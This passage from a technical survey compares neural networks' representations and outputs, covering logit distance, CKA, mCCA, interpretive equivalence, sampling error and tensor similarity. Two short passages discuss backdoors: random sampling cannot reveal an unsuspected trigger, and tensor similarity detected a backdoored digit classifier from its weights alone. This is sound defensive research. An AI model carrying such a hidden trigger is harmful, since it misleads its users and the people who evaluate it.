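We can restate the concept theorem in these terms. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the linear probes, and let the concept's value $c$ be drawn from $p_h(\cdot \mid x)$. The first model's probe already gives the true probabilities, so no predictor can have a lower loss. The KL divergence of the best probe on the second model is then exactly the usable information that the second model lacks, and the theorem becomes

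$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(f' \to c) \;\ge\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(f \to c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2\, d_{\text{logit}}^2 .$$

To compare whole representations rather than single concepts, Almudévar and Ortega first allow every predictor. Their condition for functional similarity on a task $Y$ is then

$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0.$$

Their condition for representational similarity is the condition for functional similarity with the input $X$ in place of the target $Y$. Representational similarity is therefore functional similarity on the task of reconstructing the input, which is why agreement on richer tasks constrains representations more.

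They checked this ordering on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They took networks trained on the 100 classes and stitched pairs together in both directions. To score a pair, they divided the accuracy of each stitched network by that of the intact one and kept the lower ratio. They repeated this for the 20 groups with the same frozen representations. The scores for the groups were at least as high as those for the 100 classes, with rare exceptions near the top of the scale. They attribute these exceptions to noise in training the adapters.

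How much of a representation does the full vector of logits pin down? Under the diversity condition, $LL^\top$ is invertible, and

$$f(x) = (LL^\top)^{-1} L\, u(x).$$

The embedding is therefore a linear function of the logits, so a task that requires all the logits requires everything in the embedding. But the task does not require everything in the input. For example, two digit classifiers can have identical logits even if only one keeps the ink colour in an early layer.

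Reconstructing the input itself is hard to test, so Almudévar and Ortega measure how well each representation predicts the other. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of maps, their score in one direction is

$$S_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_1 \to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\,\|Z_2 - \psi(Z_1)\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)},$$

the fraction of the variance in $Z_2$ that the best map explains. They take the lower of the scores for the two directions, because a later layer is often predictable from an earlier one but not the other way round.

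Enlarging the family $\mathcal{V}$ can only raise the score. For the four pictures in the earlier comparison of models A and B, the score is 0.60 if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only rotations and reflections, 0.64 if it also includes uniform scaling, and 1 if it contains every linear map. Whether A and B count as similar depends on the intended predictor, so anyone using the score has to choose $\mathcal{V}$ to suit their purpose.

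Across 58 trained vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers, pairs with a score near 1 nearly always had stitched accuracies above 95% of the original. Many pairs with low scores did too, presumably because the networks kept different details that didn't matter for the task. In fully connected networks, the score for rotations with uniform scaling explained 94% of the variance in CKA but only 65% of the variance in SVCCA, which discards low-variance directions.

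The score weights each direction by its variance, so it can miss differences in low-variance directions. In the earlier example, two models' embeddings agree on a coordinate of size 10 but have uncorrelated coordinates of size 1. The best linear map explains 99% of the variance between them, even though they can disagree about cat versus dog on half of the pictures. Only a score of exactly 1 guarantees that nothing is missing. The experiments covered only supervised vision models, none of them transformers, and compared them within broad types of architecture.

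### A shared algorithm

Two networks can contain the same information and still process it differently. Sun and Toneva define interpretive equivalence, a way to judge whether two networks run the same algorithm without having to write the algorithm down.

Here, a network implements an algorithm if groups of its activations can be matched to the algorithm's variables so that changing a group has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The distance between two algorithms, $d_{\text{interp}}$, is the largest gap between an implementation of either algorithm and the nearest implementation of the other. Two algorithms are approximately equivalent if this distance is small.

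The algorithms' level of detail has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, as Sun and Toneva prove, the definition only requires two networks to have the same outputs, because "compute the output from the input in one step" describes any two such networks equally well.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so in practice they sample some. They alter parts of the first network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which gives another implementation of the same algorithm. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the first network's activations are closer to those of its altered version than to those of the second network, and let $p_2$ be the same probability with the networks' roles swapped. If activations reveal nothing about which network is which, both should be about a half. If the two networks are always easy to tell apart, both are 1. The score is

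$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|.$$

The score can mislead because it depends only on the sum $p_1 + p_2$. Suppose the first network's versions have nearly identical activations, while the second network's versions are widely scattered around them. Then $p_1$ is near 1 and $p_2$ is near 0, so the score is close to 1 even though the groups are easy to tell apart. Looking at both probabilities is safer.

The theory connects $d_{\text{interp}}$ to a distance between activations, $D_{\text{int}}$. To compute it, one joins the activations of all layers into a single vector, predicts each network's vector from the other's with the best linear map that doesn't stretch any vector, and keeps the larger error. The bounds are

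$$\frac{D_{\text{int}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{K + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + D_{\text{int}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta .$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Delta$ | A bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs |
| $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | The error when a linear map predicts a network's outputs from any of its layers, or any layer from its outputs |
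| $\kappa_1, \kappa_2$ | The largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm |
| $\omega$ | The error from judging an implementation by its activations alone |
| $K$ | How strongly a change in the network can change its activations |

The upper bound is never below $\kappa_1 + \kappa_2$, so it can show that two algorithms are close only if each allows little variation among its implementations. Sun and Toneva expect the allowed variation to be substantial in their own tests.

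The lower bound is meant to show that different activations imply different algorithms, but it is never positive. To see why, start from the first network's activations and predict its outputs, with an error of at most $\delta_1$. These are within $\Delta$ of the second network's outputs, from which one can predict the second network's activations with an error of at most $\delta_2$. The same works in reverse, so

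$$D_{\text{int}} \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta .$$

Sun and Toneva prove this inequality as a lemma, under assumptions that the lower bound also requires. The numerator of the lower bound is therefore at most zero, so the bound implies only that a distance is not negative.

The lemma is more interesting in its own right because it bounds the difference between hidden activations by the difference between outputs. But it requires every layer to be close to a linear function of the outputs. In the permutation task, the answer is yes or no, while a layer of a sorting network may hold ten sorted numbers. No linear function of the answer can recover those numbers, so $\delta$ is large and the lemma allows the activations to be very different.

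The evidence for interpretive equivalence therefore comes mainly from experiments. The permutation test is the most convincing, because the right answer is known. For each of the six hard-coded algorithms, Sun and Toneva trained 100 networks with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. They trained each network so that changing its activations had the same effects as changing the hard-coded program's variables. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores.

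The intermediate scores among the four sorting algorithms make sense because the algorithms all sort the list but differ in the final check. One tests whether neighbouring numbers in the sorted list all differ by the same amount, and another tests whether odd and even numbers alternate.

Earlier studies of how GPT-2 and Pythia complete sentences about John and Mary provided the expected answer. They found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same mechanism, while Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten versions of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads that don't matter for the task with those heads' outputs for a sentence in which the names are swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

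The average scores within and between the two families matched this expectation. But Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, for unclear reasons. Models in a family also share their training data and much of their design, so similar activations within a family may not come from a shared algorithm. Making the altered versions also requires first finding out which heads matter.

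A further test within GPT-2 compared the task of naming a word's part of speech after a few examples with ordinary next-token prediction. The score between the two tasks was 0.48 across all tokens. It was about the same when the next token was an article or a preposition, and clearly higher when it was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which fits the idea that predicting those tokens depends mostly on grammar. But 0.48 is higher than the average score among the sorting algorithms, which suggests that one can't directly compare scores from different tasks.

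### Translating one model's hidden variables into another's

The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell offer another way to make sense of shared content: one agent's hidden variable should be a function of the other's. Their guarantee tolerates small errors in its conditions, and in a simple case we can work out how the error grows. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what both agents observe, $\Lambda$ the first agent's variable and $\Lambda'$ the second's. Suppose that once $\Lambda'$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ share at most $\varepsilon$ bits of information, and that either part alone leaves at most $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$. Then

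$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda') \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda') + H(\Lambda \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \;\le\; \varepsilon + 2\eta .$$

This holds because each part reveals $\Lambda$ almost completely. Any information about $\Lambda$ missing from $\Lambda'$ would be shared by the two parts, and $\Lambda'$ accounts for nearly all the information they share. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.02$, for example, at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain. The errors add up without a large factor like the one that converts a KL divergence into a logit distance. However, the result allows errors only in the other conditions, so the two agents must still agree exactly on the distribution of what they observe. The function from $\Lambda'$ to $\Lambda$ can also be any function, including one that is as hard to compute as breaking a cipher.

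### Where the tests disagree

The sorting and counting networks show how a probe can miss a difference in algorithm. In both kinds of network, the output layer can compute from the last embedding whether the list is a permutation, so a linear probe for that concept succeeds on both. Even a thorough comparison of the last layer might find no difference, because the sorting and counting happen in earlier layers.

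The two networks described earlier are the opposite case. They differ only in hidden neurons that no later layer uses, so changing those neurons has no effect on the task. Sun and Toneva would therefore treat both networks as implementations of the same algorithm, even if a linear probe for colour works on only one of them.

When a network encodes something nonlinearly, a layer can contain information that a linear probe cannot extract. If one layer stores an angle (from 0 up to 360 degrees) as a single number and another stores its sine and cosine, each layer determines the other. But a linear probe can tell whether the angle is between 90 and 270 degrees only from the second layer, by checking whether the cosine is negative. Comparing the layers with unrestricted predictors would hide this difference, which matters to anyone who uses linear probes.

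Which test to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a teacher's probes to carry over to a student needs linear readability. At the last layer, the logit distance gives a proven guarantee of this, though often a loose one. Someone who wants to apply an analysis of a small model's algorithm to a large model needs a stronger form of similarity, which no known output distance guarantees for ordinary networks.

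## Estimating the distances from few samples

The bounds for the last layer concern averages over the whole input distribution, but researchers can run two models on only a limited number of inputs. A small sample can make the models look closer or further apart than they are, depending on the measure and on which inputs the sample leaves out.

### Sampling the outputs

The squared logit distance is the average over inputs of $Z(x) = \|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2$, where $u$ and $u'$ are the two models' centred logits. The mean of $Z$ over $N$ random inputs is an unbiased estimate of this average, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $Z$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$. The estimate works well if $Z$ is similar on most inputs.

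Suppose instead that $Z$ is 1 on 99.9% of inputs and 10,000 on the rest. The true squared distance is about 11, so the logit distance is 3.3. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the squared distance is about 10, almost as large as the squared distance. More than a third of such samples contain none of the rare inputs and give a logit distance of exactly 1. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling from the sample, can't detect the missing inputs, because every resample also gives 1 and the confidence interval has zero width.

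Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out that the logit distance can be infinite, although any finite sample gives a finite estimate. A floor $\tau$ on the probabilities keeps the distance finite. Two centred logits for the same label can then differ by at most $2|\log \tau|$, so with $k$ labels $Z$ is at most $4k(\log\tau)^2$. But this limit is too high to be very useful. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value of $Z$. With 100 labels, a floor of one in a million, and a true logit distance of 17, as for the logit-trained students on CIFAR-100, it requires about 13 million images to guarantee the squared distance to within 10% with 95% confidence. Far fewer are enough if $Z$ varies little, but one can't know that without looking at the data.

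We don't need every label's probability to estimate $Z$. Centring subtracts the average log-probability, so

$$Z(x) = k \cdot \mathrm{Var}_y\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p'(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $y$ is a label drawn uniformly at random. If an interface gives the log-probability of any token we choose, we can ask for a few hundred random tokens and multiply the sample variance by $k$.

Many interfaces return only the most likely tokens, which is much less useful. The labels that both models return give a lower limit on $Z$, because adding labels can only increase the sum of squared deviations from the mean, but they give no upper limit. With $\rho = 10$, models D and E from the four-label example return the same top label with the same probability for every picture, although their logit distance is 14.1. An interface that returns the top 20 of a language model's 50,000 tokens hides 49,980.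 If the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the hidden tokens, those tokens alone contribute about 500 to $Z$, which corresponds to a logit distance of 22.

In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues bound the difference between two models' last-layer representations by another output distance, the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance, which raises other problems. It rescales the log-probabilities, then measures how much the difference between the models varies across inputs for each label, and across labels for each input in a chosen set. It takes the largest of these terms instead of an average, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. With 200 inputs, for instance, a standard deviation typically has an error of about 5%. If 99 labels all have the same true value and independent errors, the largest estimate is about 13%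 too high on average. The rescaling can also add noise, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be close to zero.

Nielsen and colleagues let the user choose the set of inputs, the pivot label and the label to leave out, subject to some conditions. A good choice gives a smaller LLV distance and a stronger bound. But someone who searches for the best choice and measures the distance on the same sample will tend to underestimate the distance.

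These errors matter only when the bound is close to being informative, which requires an LLV distance below $1/(2m)$ for $m$-dimensional embeddings. That threshold is 0.25 in two dimensions and 0.01 in 50. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers with an mCCA of 0.55 have an LLV distance of about 1.55, so the bound would be uninformative for them even with unlimited data.

### The constants in the bounds

To turn a logit distance into a guarantee about representations, we also need to know how strongly the logits depend on each direction of the embedding space. The bound on mCCA in the 2026 paper is

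$$\mathrm{mCCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. All later eigenvalues are zero, so this is the variance in the weakest direction that the model uses.

A language model's logit covariance matrix has billions of entries, but we can find its nonzero eigenvalues without computing it. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the embeddings and $L$ is the matrix of unembeddings, they are the nonzero eigenvalues of the $m \times m$ matrix $\Sigma L L^\top$.

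Estimates of $\mu_m$ from small samples are too low. If all $m$ directions have equal variance, the smallest sample eigenvalue from $N$ inputs is about $(1 - \sqrt{m/N})^2$ times the true one. With 50 dimensions, that factor is 0.25 for 200 inputs and 0.81 for 5,000. With 50 inputs or fewer, the estimate is exactly zero and the bound is useless. The error is conservative, since a smaller $\mu_m$ gives a weaker guarantee.

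The 2026 paper also limits the representational distance $d_{\text{rep}}$ to a constant times $d_{\text{logit}}/\sigma_{\min}$, and this bound can come out too small if we estimate $\sigma_{\min}$ from a sample. Each choice of a pivot and $m$ other labels gives a matrix $L_J$ of those labels' shifted unembeddings, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any such matrix. It depends only on the weights, so computing it requires no inputs. But with 100 labels and 50 dimensions there are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ matrices, and the smallest singular value in a sample of them can overestimate $\sigma_{\min}$ but never underestimate it. An overestimate gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem allows.

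### Sampling sets of labels

The distance $d_{\text{rep}}$ uses the same matrices. For every pivot and every set $J$ of $m$ other labels, the proof of linear identifiability gives a matrix $W_J = L_J^{-\top} L_J'^\top$ that should map the second model's embeddings to the first's. The squared distance is the average of $\|f(x) - W_J f'(x)\|^2$ over inputs, pivots and sets of labels.

For the Synth dataset, which has seven labels and two dimensions, Nielsen and colleagues computed all 105 combinations of a pivot and a set of labels. For CIFAR-100, they used every pivot with 200 random sets of labels each. For SUB, they used 250 of the roughly 65 million possible sets for each pivot. They argue that these samples are enough because each label is almost certain to appear at least once.

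It is true that every label will appear, but this doesn't ensure an accurate average. Since

$$f(x) - W_J f'(x) = L_J^{-\top}\big(L_J^\top f(x) - L_J'^\top f'(x)\big),$$

the error for a set of labels is the difference in outputs on those labels multiplied by an inverse matrix, which is huge if the labels' unembeddings are nearly dependent. Suppose that one set in 100,000 has a squared error a million times larger than the others. These sets contribute ten times as much to the average as all the others combined, yet a sample of 20,000 sets has an 82% chance of missing them. The estimate of $d_{\text{rep}}$ would then be too low by a factor of 3.3.

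Such extreme cases may not be rare. For square matrices of independent Gaussian numbers, the expected squared size of the inverse is infinite, because nearly singular matrices are too common. Learned unembeddings aren't independent Gaussian numbers, and $d_{\text{rep}}$ is finite because the number of label sets is finite. But its value may still depend mostly on sets that no realistic sample contains.

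The paper's published values are still useful for comparing students under the same sampling scheme, especially when the values differ by a factor of 100, but they may be far below the full average. When combining results from several teachers, Nielsen and colleagues also gave less weight to teachers whose students varied more. Large values of $d_{\text{rep}}$ likely have large variances, so this weighting probably lowers the averages further.

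If we multiply each error by $L_J^\top$, the inverse disappears, and so does the need to sample. Nielsen and colleagues prove an identity that is equivalent to

$$\underset{\text{pivots},\, J}{\text{average}}\; \big\|L_J^\top\big(f(x) - W_J f'(x)\big)\big\|^2 = \frac{2m}{k-1}\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2 .$$

The logit distance is therefore a version of $d_{\text{rep}}$ that gives little weight to directions in which the chosen unembeddings barely differ. These directions make $d_{\text{rep}}$ hard to estimate.

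### Too few inputs make representations look alike

With one-dimensional embeddings and two inputs, the correlation between any two models is 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. The same thing happens in higher dimensions with too few inputs. Suppose we run $N$ inputs through two models with $m$-dimensional embeddings and centre every column. Each column then has $N$ entries that sum to zero, so it lies in an $(N-1)$-dimensional space. If $N \le m+1$, the $m$ columns of a generic representation span this whole space. Any weighted sum of one model's columns is then also a weighted sum of the other's, so all $N-1$ canonical correlations, and hence their mean, equal 1 whatever the models compute. Kornblith and colleagues raised this small-sample problem.

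The score for unrelated representations falls slowly as inputs are added. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write the sum of the squared canonical correlations as the sum of all squared inner products between two sets of $m$ perpendicular unit vectors, one set for each representation. For unrelated representations, each of the $m^2$ squared inner products averages $1/(N-1)$, so the mean squared correlation is $m/(N-1)$. The mean correlation is about $0.85\sqrt{m/N}$ when $N$ is much larger than $m$.

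The table shows what to expect for two unrelated Gaussian representations with 50 dimensions. The true score is 0 in every case.

| Inputs | mCCA | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 501 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5,001 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |

To bring the chance level of mCCA below 0.1, we need about 72 inputs per dimension, or about 295,000 for a language model with 4,096 dimensions. This is feasible because every token position in a text provides an embedding, although neighbouring positions are not independent and so add less information than independent inputs would. The distillation experiments of Nielsen and colleagues meet this requirement because their embeddings have few dimensions. On CIFAR-100, they have 10,000 test images and 50 dimensions, so the chance level is about 0.06. Sampling error therefore can't explain why the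 KL students have an mCCA of only 0.52 with their teachers and the logit-trained students about 0.77.

The CKA column comes from an approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, take from earlier statistical work. For unrelated random representations with $P_1$ and $P_2$ dimensions,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1 + N + 1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{P_2}{P_2 + N + 1}} .$$

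When both representations have many more dimensions than there are inputs, the similarity computed from their Gram matrices is close to 1. The diagonal of each Gram matrix contains the inner product of each input's representation with itself. These entries are always positive, and in high dimensions they are much larger than the off-diagonal entries, so the two matrices are similar regardless of what the models compute.

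Debiased CKA removes the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Kornblith and colleagues added this correction in a later version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have kept publishing results without it. Debiased scores can be negative, and they average about zero for unrelated representations.

Murphy and colleagues show how misleading uncorrected CKA can be. They compared two image networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI and made no difference for MEG. In both cases the score rose from layer to layer, which could easily have been mistaken for a finding about the networks. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct order, it was slightly positive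 for fMRI and still about zero for MEG.

The Procrustes distance has the same problem, because with few inputs the best rotation partly fits noise. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) listed the number of inputs and neurons needed to estimate such distances as an open issue. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) address the number of inputs in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. They prove that with $N$ inputs and dimension $m$, the error of the usual estimate of the squared distance, per dimension, is at most of order $m/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithms. They also construct a case in which it is of order $\sqrt{m/N}$. At either rate, halving the error takes four times as many inputs. Keeping the error fixed when the dimension doubles takes four times as many inputs under the upper bound, but only twice as many in the constructed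 case.

The gap between these results is large in practice. In the constructed case, two representations consist of independent random signs. For an error of 10%, the formula gives 72 inputs per dimension, or 72,000 for 1,000 dimensions. Guaranteeing the same accuracy through the upper bound would require more than 700 million inputs.

Pospisil and colleagues also tested the usual estimate on two ResNet-50 networks with different initialisations and training procedures. They took 100 neurons from the last hidden layer of each and used 432,064 images to find the true similarity. With small samples, the usual estimate was up to three times too high. In samples of 50 images, the error tended to be smaller for sets of neurons with a higher effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions that carry much of the variance), with a correlation of −0.31. A training method that produces representations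 with a lower effective dimension could therefore appear to make networks more alike when it doesn't.

The alternative estimator combines products of activations from different inputs, which avoids most of the bias, and provides confidence intervals. The intervals are reliable but can be very wide. For two groups of 40 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse, the interval from 400 images covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, the similarity was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75. The estimator also did worse than the usual one when the true similarity was 1, so it is most useful when the representations may be quite different.

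Sample size also changes the quantity that a nearest-neighbour score estimates. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) averages the overlap between lists of ten neighbours over ten random samples of 1,000 inputs. Averaging reduces the noise, but each list still covers the nearest 1% of inputs. With samples of 10,000, each list would cover the nearest 0.1%, which could give a different score even without noise.

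### Too few neurons have the opposite effect

Neuroscientists can record only a small share of the neurons in a brain region. People who study artificial networks can read all of them, but sometimes keep a random subset to save memory. Debiased CKA doesn't correct for this. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that its expected value is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

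$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a + \gamma_a - 1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b + \gamma_b - 1}}\,,$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of sampled neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ the effective dimensions of the full representations. If two representations match perfectly, both have an effective dimension of 300, and we sample 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA is only about 0.40. Adding more inputs does not help.

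The error comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each representation with itself. The same sampled neuron appears on both sides of the comparison, which makes the denominator too large. Chun and colleagues remove these coinciding terms, just as the usual correction removes coinciding inputs. In simulations with perfectly matched representations, their estimator recovered a score near 1 even with few neurons. It still has a small bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

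Kang and colleagues explain that as the number of neurons falls, the directions with the least variance blend into each other first, while the highest-variance directions stay distinct longer. Their correction assumes that the variances follow a power law, and even then it can recover only the highest-variance directions. This seriously limits comparisons with outputs, because the unembeddings can make a low-variance direction just as important as a high-variance one.

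Using too few inputs inflates mCCA and ordinary CKA, while using too few neurons lowers CKA. If a study has both problems, the two errors can offset each other and produce a plausible CKA score by accident.

### Inputs that the sample misses

A random sample of $N$ inputs misses a region of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^N$. For 1,000 inputs and a region of probability 0.001, the chance of missing it is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. It takes about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the region.

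If two models' outputs are within some tolerance of each other on all of 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they differ by more than that on at most 0.3% of inputs. But the sample doesn't limit how far apart the outputs can be on those inputs. The true average of $Z$ would. If the squared logit distance over the whole distribution is 0.01, the average of $Z$ within a region of probability 0.001 can't exceed $0.01/0.001 = 10$. A sample average of 0.01 doesn't guarantee such a bound, and neither does a high mCCA on the sample.

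If we know which inputs to worry about, we can sample them separately and weight the results:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = (1-p)\, d_{\text{common}}^2 + p\, d_{\text{rare}}^2 .$$

In the earlier example, where $Z$ is 1 on common inputs and 10,000 on rare ones, sampling 500 inputs of each kind would give the correct answer. This requires knowing how to find the rare inputs and roughly how probable they are, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody suspects.

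### Comparing functions without data

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid sampling by calculating an average over inputs exactly, from the weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, appeared in May 2026. It meets their three criteria (independence from sampled data, indifference to weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and efficiency), but only for networks that multiply instead of using the usual activation functions. The basic building block of these networks is a bilinear layer,

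$$\mathcal{A}(x) = D\big((L\tilde x) \odot (R\tilde x)\big), \qquad \tilde x = (1, x),$$

where $D$, $L$ and $R$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is a quadratic polynomial in the input. Stacking layers gives polynomials of higher degree, and attention becomes polynomial too if one replaces its softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns.

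For inputs whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussian variables, tensor similarity is the cosine

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{A}(x)^\top \mathcal{B}(x)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\mathcal{A}(x)\|^2 \;\, \mathbb{E}\|\mathcal{B}(x)\|^2}} .$$

The average of any polynomial over Gaussian inputs has a closed form. For two quadratic functions $x^\top A x$ and $x^\top B x$ with symmetric matrices, the numerator of the similarity is $\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB)$. For $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, for example, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 3, so the similarity is 1/3. A deep network would have too many polynomial coefficients to store, but the calculation can proceed layer by layer without writing them out.

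This makes it possible to detect the backdoor in the house-number network without knowing the trigger. A polynomial of fixed degree can't change in one region and stay the same everywhere else, so learning to respond to the black diamond must also alter the function on other inputs. Tensor similarity detected the change, but comparisons on clean pictures did not. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also calculated it separately for each output and found that the change concerned the digit 9.

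Even at a score of exactly 1, one function can be a positive multiple of the other. For example, multiplying model A's logits for the cat picture by 10 raises the probability of "cat" from 73% to more than 99.99%, but the similarity stays at 1. A score of 0.999 is much weaker evidence than a score of 1, because an average of 0.999 doesn't limit the difference on any particular input. The average is also over Gaussian noise, which looks nothing like photographs or text.

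Tensor similarity compares functions, so it could replace the output distance in the epsilon-delta claim but not the representational distance. One could apply it to the part of a network that ends at a hidden layer, but rotating that layer would change the score because tensor similarity compares output coordinates one by one. It also doesn't apply to ordinary transformers or ReLU networks.

### A procedure for comparing two models

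For ordinary networks, sampling is unavoidable. The following steps guard against the errors described above.

1. Choose the input distribution before looking at any scores, and describe it. Draw separate samples for rare kinds of input that matter, and report them separately as well as in a weighted average.
2. Split the inputs in two. Use one half to make choices, such as the pivot label or the inputs for the LLV distance, and the other half to measure. For mCCA, find the weighted sums on one half and calculate their correlations on the other. The held-out score is usually a little too low and the ordinary score too high, so report both.
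3. Use at least 72 inputs per dimension for mCCA, and more if the inputs are related, as tokens from the same text are. Repeat the calculation with half and a quarter of the inputs. If the score is still changing, the sample is too small.
4. Record log-probabilities for all labels or for a random selection of them, not only for the most likely ones. Besides the logit distance and the KL divergence, report the median and maximum of $Z$ and the share of the total that comes from the top 1% of inputs. If that share is large, the average is unreliable.
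5. Use debiased CKA, keep all neurons if possible, and state the numbers of inputs and neurons.
6. For $d_{\text{rep}}$, report how many sets of labels went into the average, the median over sets, and what happens to the average when the number of sets doubles. Don't present a bound that uses a sampled $\sigma_{\min}$ as a guarantee.
7. Run the same code on control pairs whose answers are known, with the same numbers of inputs and dimensions as the pair of interest.

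At least four control pairs are worth including. The simplest is a model and a copy whose embeddings are stretched and whose unembeddings undo the stretch. For this pair, the logit distance and $d_{\text{rep}}$ should be zero and mCCA should be 1, so any other result points to rounding or an error in the code. At the opposite extreme, shuffling one model's inputs so that its activations no longer match the other's shows what score to expect by chance.

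Models D and E, with $\rho = 10$, test whether the measures can detect different representations when the KL divergence is small. They should give a KL divergence of 0.00045, a logit distance of 14.1 and an mCCA of 0.5. Retraining one of the models with several random seeds shows how much its representations vary when only the seed changes. For questions about algorithms, altered copies like those of Sun and Toneva serve the same purpose. Ten seeds give 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling networks rather than pairs.

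## How outputs and representations compare in trained models

A bound has to hold for every pair of models in its class, including pairs that training would never produce, so trained models could be much more alike than any bound guarantees. Checking this requires comparing both their representations and their outputs, but many studies measure outputs only by accuracy. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of similar outputs, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs if their mistakes don't overlap. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers with an mCCA of 0.55 had nearly equal losses, but their outputs were far apart. Only studies that compare outputs input by input provide direct evidence about the epsilon-delta claim.

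### Do similarity measures follow function?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a good measure of similarity should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. Two popular measures failed simple versions of this test on BERT, a language model. With one of them, PWCCA, the distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random seed was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

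CKA had the opposite problem of not being sensitive enough to changes that lower accuracy. Ding and colleagues removed directions from BERT's last-layer representations, starting with those of least variance. They had to remove 97% of them before the CKA distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two models trained from different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

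They then built larger tests from collections of networks. In each collection, they took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, and computed the rank correlation between the other representations' distance from it and their difference in accuracy:

| What varies between the BERT models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
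| Pretraining seed and number of deleted directions | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that punish reliance on word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three measures track large changes, such as moving to another layer. They do much worse when the networks differ only in their random seeds, the case that matters most for comparing separately trained models. For image networks with different seeds, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted photographs was at most 0.06. But all of these correlations are with differences in accuracy, so they don't show how well the measures track differences between outputs.

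*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that applies 24 measures of representational similarity to the last hidden layer of networks for graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests use ten networks per dataset that differ only in their seed. One correlates the representational scores of all pairs with their differences in accuracy, and the other with their differences in outputs. One of the output distances is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each model's distribution to the midpoint of the two. The table gives the results for a graph network, BERT and a ResNet18. A positive number means that models with more similar representations also tended to be closer in accuracy or outputs.

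| Measure | Accuracy: graph, BERT, ResNet18 | Outputs: graph, BERT, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
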